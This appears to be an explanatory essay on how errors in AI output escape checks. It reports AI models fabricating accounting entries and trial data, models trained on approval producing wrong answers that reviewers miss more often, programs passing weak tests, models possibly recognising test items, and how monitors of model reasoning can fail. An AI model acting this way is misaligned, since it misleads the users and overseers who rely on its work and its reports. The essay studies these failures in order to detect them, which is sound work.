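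Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research team Penrose. It measured how well popular language models could close a real business's monthly books. Some models made the accounts balance by adding entries that matched no real transaction.

Suppose a shop's accounts show $12,150 in the bank, but its bank statement shows $12,400, because a customer paid $750 and someone recorded $500. The right correction is to change the recorded payment to $750. A false entry of $250 in "other income" would also make the totals agree, but the accounts would then show income that the shop never earned. They would also still show the customer as owing $250, so the shop might demand money that the customer has already paid.

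The total is exactly right after the false entry, so checking it again won't reveal the error. Someone has to ask which document supports the $250. *FinBalance* (2026), a newer accounting test, makes this question part of the task. A model receives the invoices, statements and contracts of an invented business, and must list the supporting documents for each entry it makes and report any inconsistency between the documents. Some of the documents look relevant but aren't, so citing documents at random won't work.

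Because software generates the business and its transactions, the test has a known correct answer for every entry. An accountant at a real business has no such answers to check against, and would have to open the cited documents and confirm that they justify the amounts.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers commonly improve language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss some errors, this training can reward answers whose errors are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two small models, one answering questions about long texts and the other writing programs.

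The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question and the other using the preferences of users of a public chatbot site. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which matched how people usually checked its work. They then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students up to ten minutes to judge each program.

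The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people recognised as wrong, which is the detection rate of human review.

| Task and source of the reward | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training | Rise in outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% | 6 points |
| Questions, general user preferences | 53% | 30% | 9 points |
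| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% | 14 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. People approved more outputs mainly because they missed more errors. They spent as much time on the outputs as before, or slightly more, so they hadn't become careless.

The training also removed some signs that an automated check could have used. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, whereas before training they might begin by defending one option and end by defending another. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training they often passed all of the reviewer's tests. A classifier that uses a model's internal signals did no better than chance on the trained programming model, although a similar method had reached an AUROC of 0.99 on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code.

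Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. Only the reward differed, so this comparison is the best evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem. The models were small even by 2024 standards and the reviewers had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current models or more thorough reviewers.

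*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found a similar pattern in other tasks when it compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On questions about products, all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured became more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers rose by about 10%, empty rhetoric by 6%, and unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements by about 4% each.

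### Programs that pass weak tests

Training can also select errors that were already there without making them more frequent. Zhang (2026) examined this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using short programming tasks that have about three tests each and about 105 extra tests per task from a related project. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones.

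The first copy earned 2,821 rewards for programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Some of these programs were correct, because the extra tests have mistakes too. Zhang used written rules to check them all and found that about 48% were wrong. With two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

These false passes made the first copy's success rate in training look 8.4 percentage points better than it was. They were as common in the first steps of training as they were later, and the untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. On new tasks, the copy trained with the extra tests was only 0.2 points more accurate than the first copy. At this scale, the weak tests mainly made the model look more capable than it was and did little to reduce its actual ability.

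This seems to conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that their programming model's errors became harder to detect with training. But Zhang counted how often wrong programs passed the tests used in training, while Wen and colleagues measured whether people recognised wrong programs. Zhang's tasks were also short, the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the training lasted only 400 steps. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to produce more false passes.

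Selection also happens without training, whenever software retries a task until its output passes a check. The check described earlier flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If attempts are independent and the system is wrong 10% of the time, 2.3% of the outputs that finally pass are wrong. On a hard task that the system gets wrong 90% of the time, correct outputs that pass make up 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of attempts and wrong ones that pass make up 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, so about 65% of the outputs that finally pass are wrong. If the check is a fixed rule, running it again would flag none of these wrong outputs.

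Software should therefore record how many attempts an output took. An output that passed on the twentieth attempt is much more suspect than one that passed on the first, even if they look equally good. A developer can also look for weak tests before training begins. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

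### A fabricated clinical trial

A person can also ask a model for false data. In 2023, the Italian eye specialists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare did this to warn other researchers, and published the results in JAMA Ophthalmology. They had GPT-4 create a dataset for a clinical trial that never took place. The dataset had about 300 invented participants and wrongly showed that one eye operation gave better results than another.

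The journal Nature asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to screen the dataset for signs of fabrication. They found that many participants' names didn't match their recorded sex. Measurements from before and after the operation were also unrelated, whereas a real patient's later results depend partly on the earlier ones. The first finding came from a cross-field rule and the second from a comparison over time, like a delta check applied to the whole group.

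Too many of the participants' ages ended in 7 or 8. In a real trial of 300 adults, about 20% of ages should end in one of these digits. The standard deviation of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 300) = 2.3 percentage points, so a share above about 27% would be hard to attribute to chance. The values from the eye scans passed the same kind of test, so a screen needs several different rules.

Screening found these faults because nobody had made the data satisfy those rules. Current models may also produce more realistic data without special effort. A dataset that passes a screen might therefore be genuine, or its maker might have discarded earlier versions that failed. More statistics can't rule out the second possibility, but an honest researcher can show the hospital records behind the data.

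### Records that the producer did not write

All the failed checks described so far used only material that the producer of the error had written or could change. A court database, a bank statement or a hospital record is outside the producer's control. For example, a model that invents a case can't add it to the court's database.

Finding and reading the records takes the most work. Software can search for a title in seconds, but a person or another model still has to decide whether the source supports the claim. Automatic searches also raise false alarms when a real source isn't online. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations and has a higher rate of false alarms than of misses, but it doesn't give a figure for false alarms. If 2% of citations were flawed and the tool also flagged 10% of sound ones, only about 17% of its flags would be right. In a document with 50 sound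 citations, an editor would have to investigate about five of them unnecessarily.

An outside record can also be wrong, like the invented patient's potassium of 7.4, and a faithful summary would repeat the error. Some records that look independent also share a source. GPTZero reports that trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated claims from the KPMG report, and that ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. Someone checking one of those claims with a web search could find several sources that agree because they all copied the original error. Confirmation from other pages is weak evidence unless it comes from someone with direct knowledge, such as the company that supposedly uses the AI system.

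### Unannounced items with known answers

A laboratory can send a sample with a known value through its normal process under an invented patient's name. Staff then handle it like any other sample, so the check also covers labelling, transport and reporting. Developers can do the same by mixing questions with known answers, including some with missing inputs, into a system's ordinary work.

This measures how often the system fails, but it won't find the errors in real work. It also takes many items to show that failures are rare. If a system correctly reports 100 out of 100 missing inputs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Someone has to write new items regularly, and the software must keep the answers out of real patients' records or customers' accounts.

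A stronger objection is that the system may detect which items are tests. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming a test collection made models significantly more accurate on its questions, which suggests that the models had learned some of its patterns. Items copied from public tests would therefore give too favourable a result. Removing an essential input from real requests is safer, because they are otherwise typical of the system's work.

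Training on similar items causes the same problem. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 included requests with missing images, and the model then answered only 9% of questions about removed charts. But in the test by Asadi and colleagues, it was among the models that described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on the 9% could have badly underestimated how often the model would invent an image in other uses.

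### Keeping a check out of training

A check is more informative about errors if nobody has trained or selected the system to pass it. For example, the forecaster adjusted to obey one consistency rule obeyed it more often but didn't become reliably more accurate. A developer can therefore use some checks in training and reserve others for measuring the result.

Checks kept out of training can't improve the model. OpenAI's rewards for admitting a missing input probably prevented many invented answers, and leaving that training out just to keep a test independent would be hard to justify. Keeping a check out of training also gives no protection if the checks used in training are weak. Wen and colleagues got better results by rewarding true correctness, but establishing it takes a lot of work. For their reading questions, it had taken the combined judgement of three to five people with no time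 limit.

Reserved checks also become less reliable once their results guide revisions, just as secret test questions do. Even if a developer only uses a reserved check to pick the best of 20 versions, the chosen version's score will tend to be too high, partly through luck and perhaps partly through errors that the check can't detect. To measure that version, the developer then needs to use a fresh check or compare a sample of its real outputs with outside records.

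Some developers also check the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which may reveal that the model never found the image or that a tool failed. OpenAI used a second model to read this reasoning and flag deception. On an internal set of conversations, the second model had a detection rate of 84% and a positive predictive value of 81%. On ordinary conversations, it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Its positive predictive value on ordinary conversations will be lower than 81% if deception is rarer there than in the internal set.

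One objection to monitoring a model's reasoning is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training could eventually make the reasoning look plausible too. OpenAI tests part of this risk by asking models to change their reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model managed this in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This suggests that the model can't easily reshape its reasoning on request, but it doesn't test what would happen if a developer rewarded reasoning that passed the monitor.
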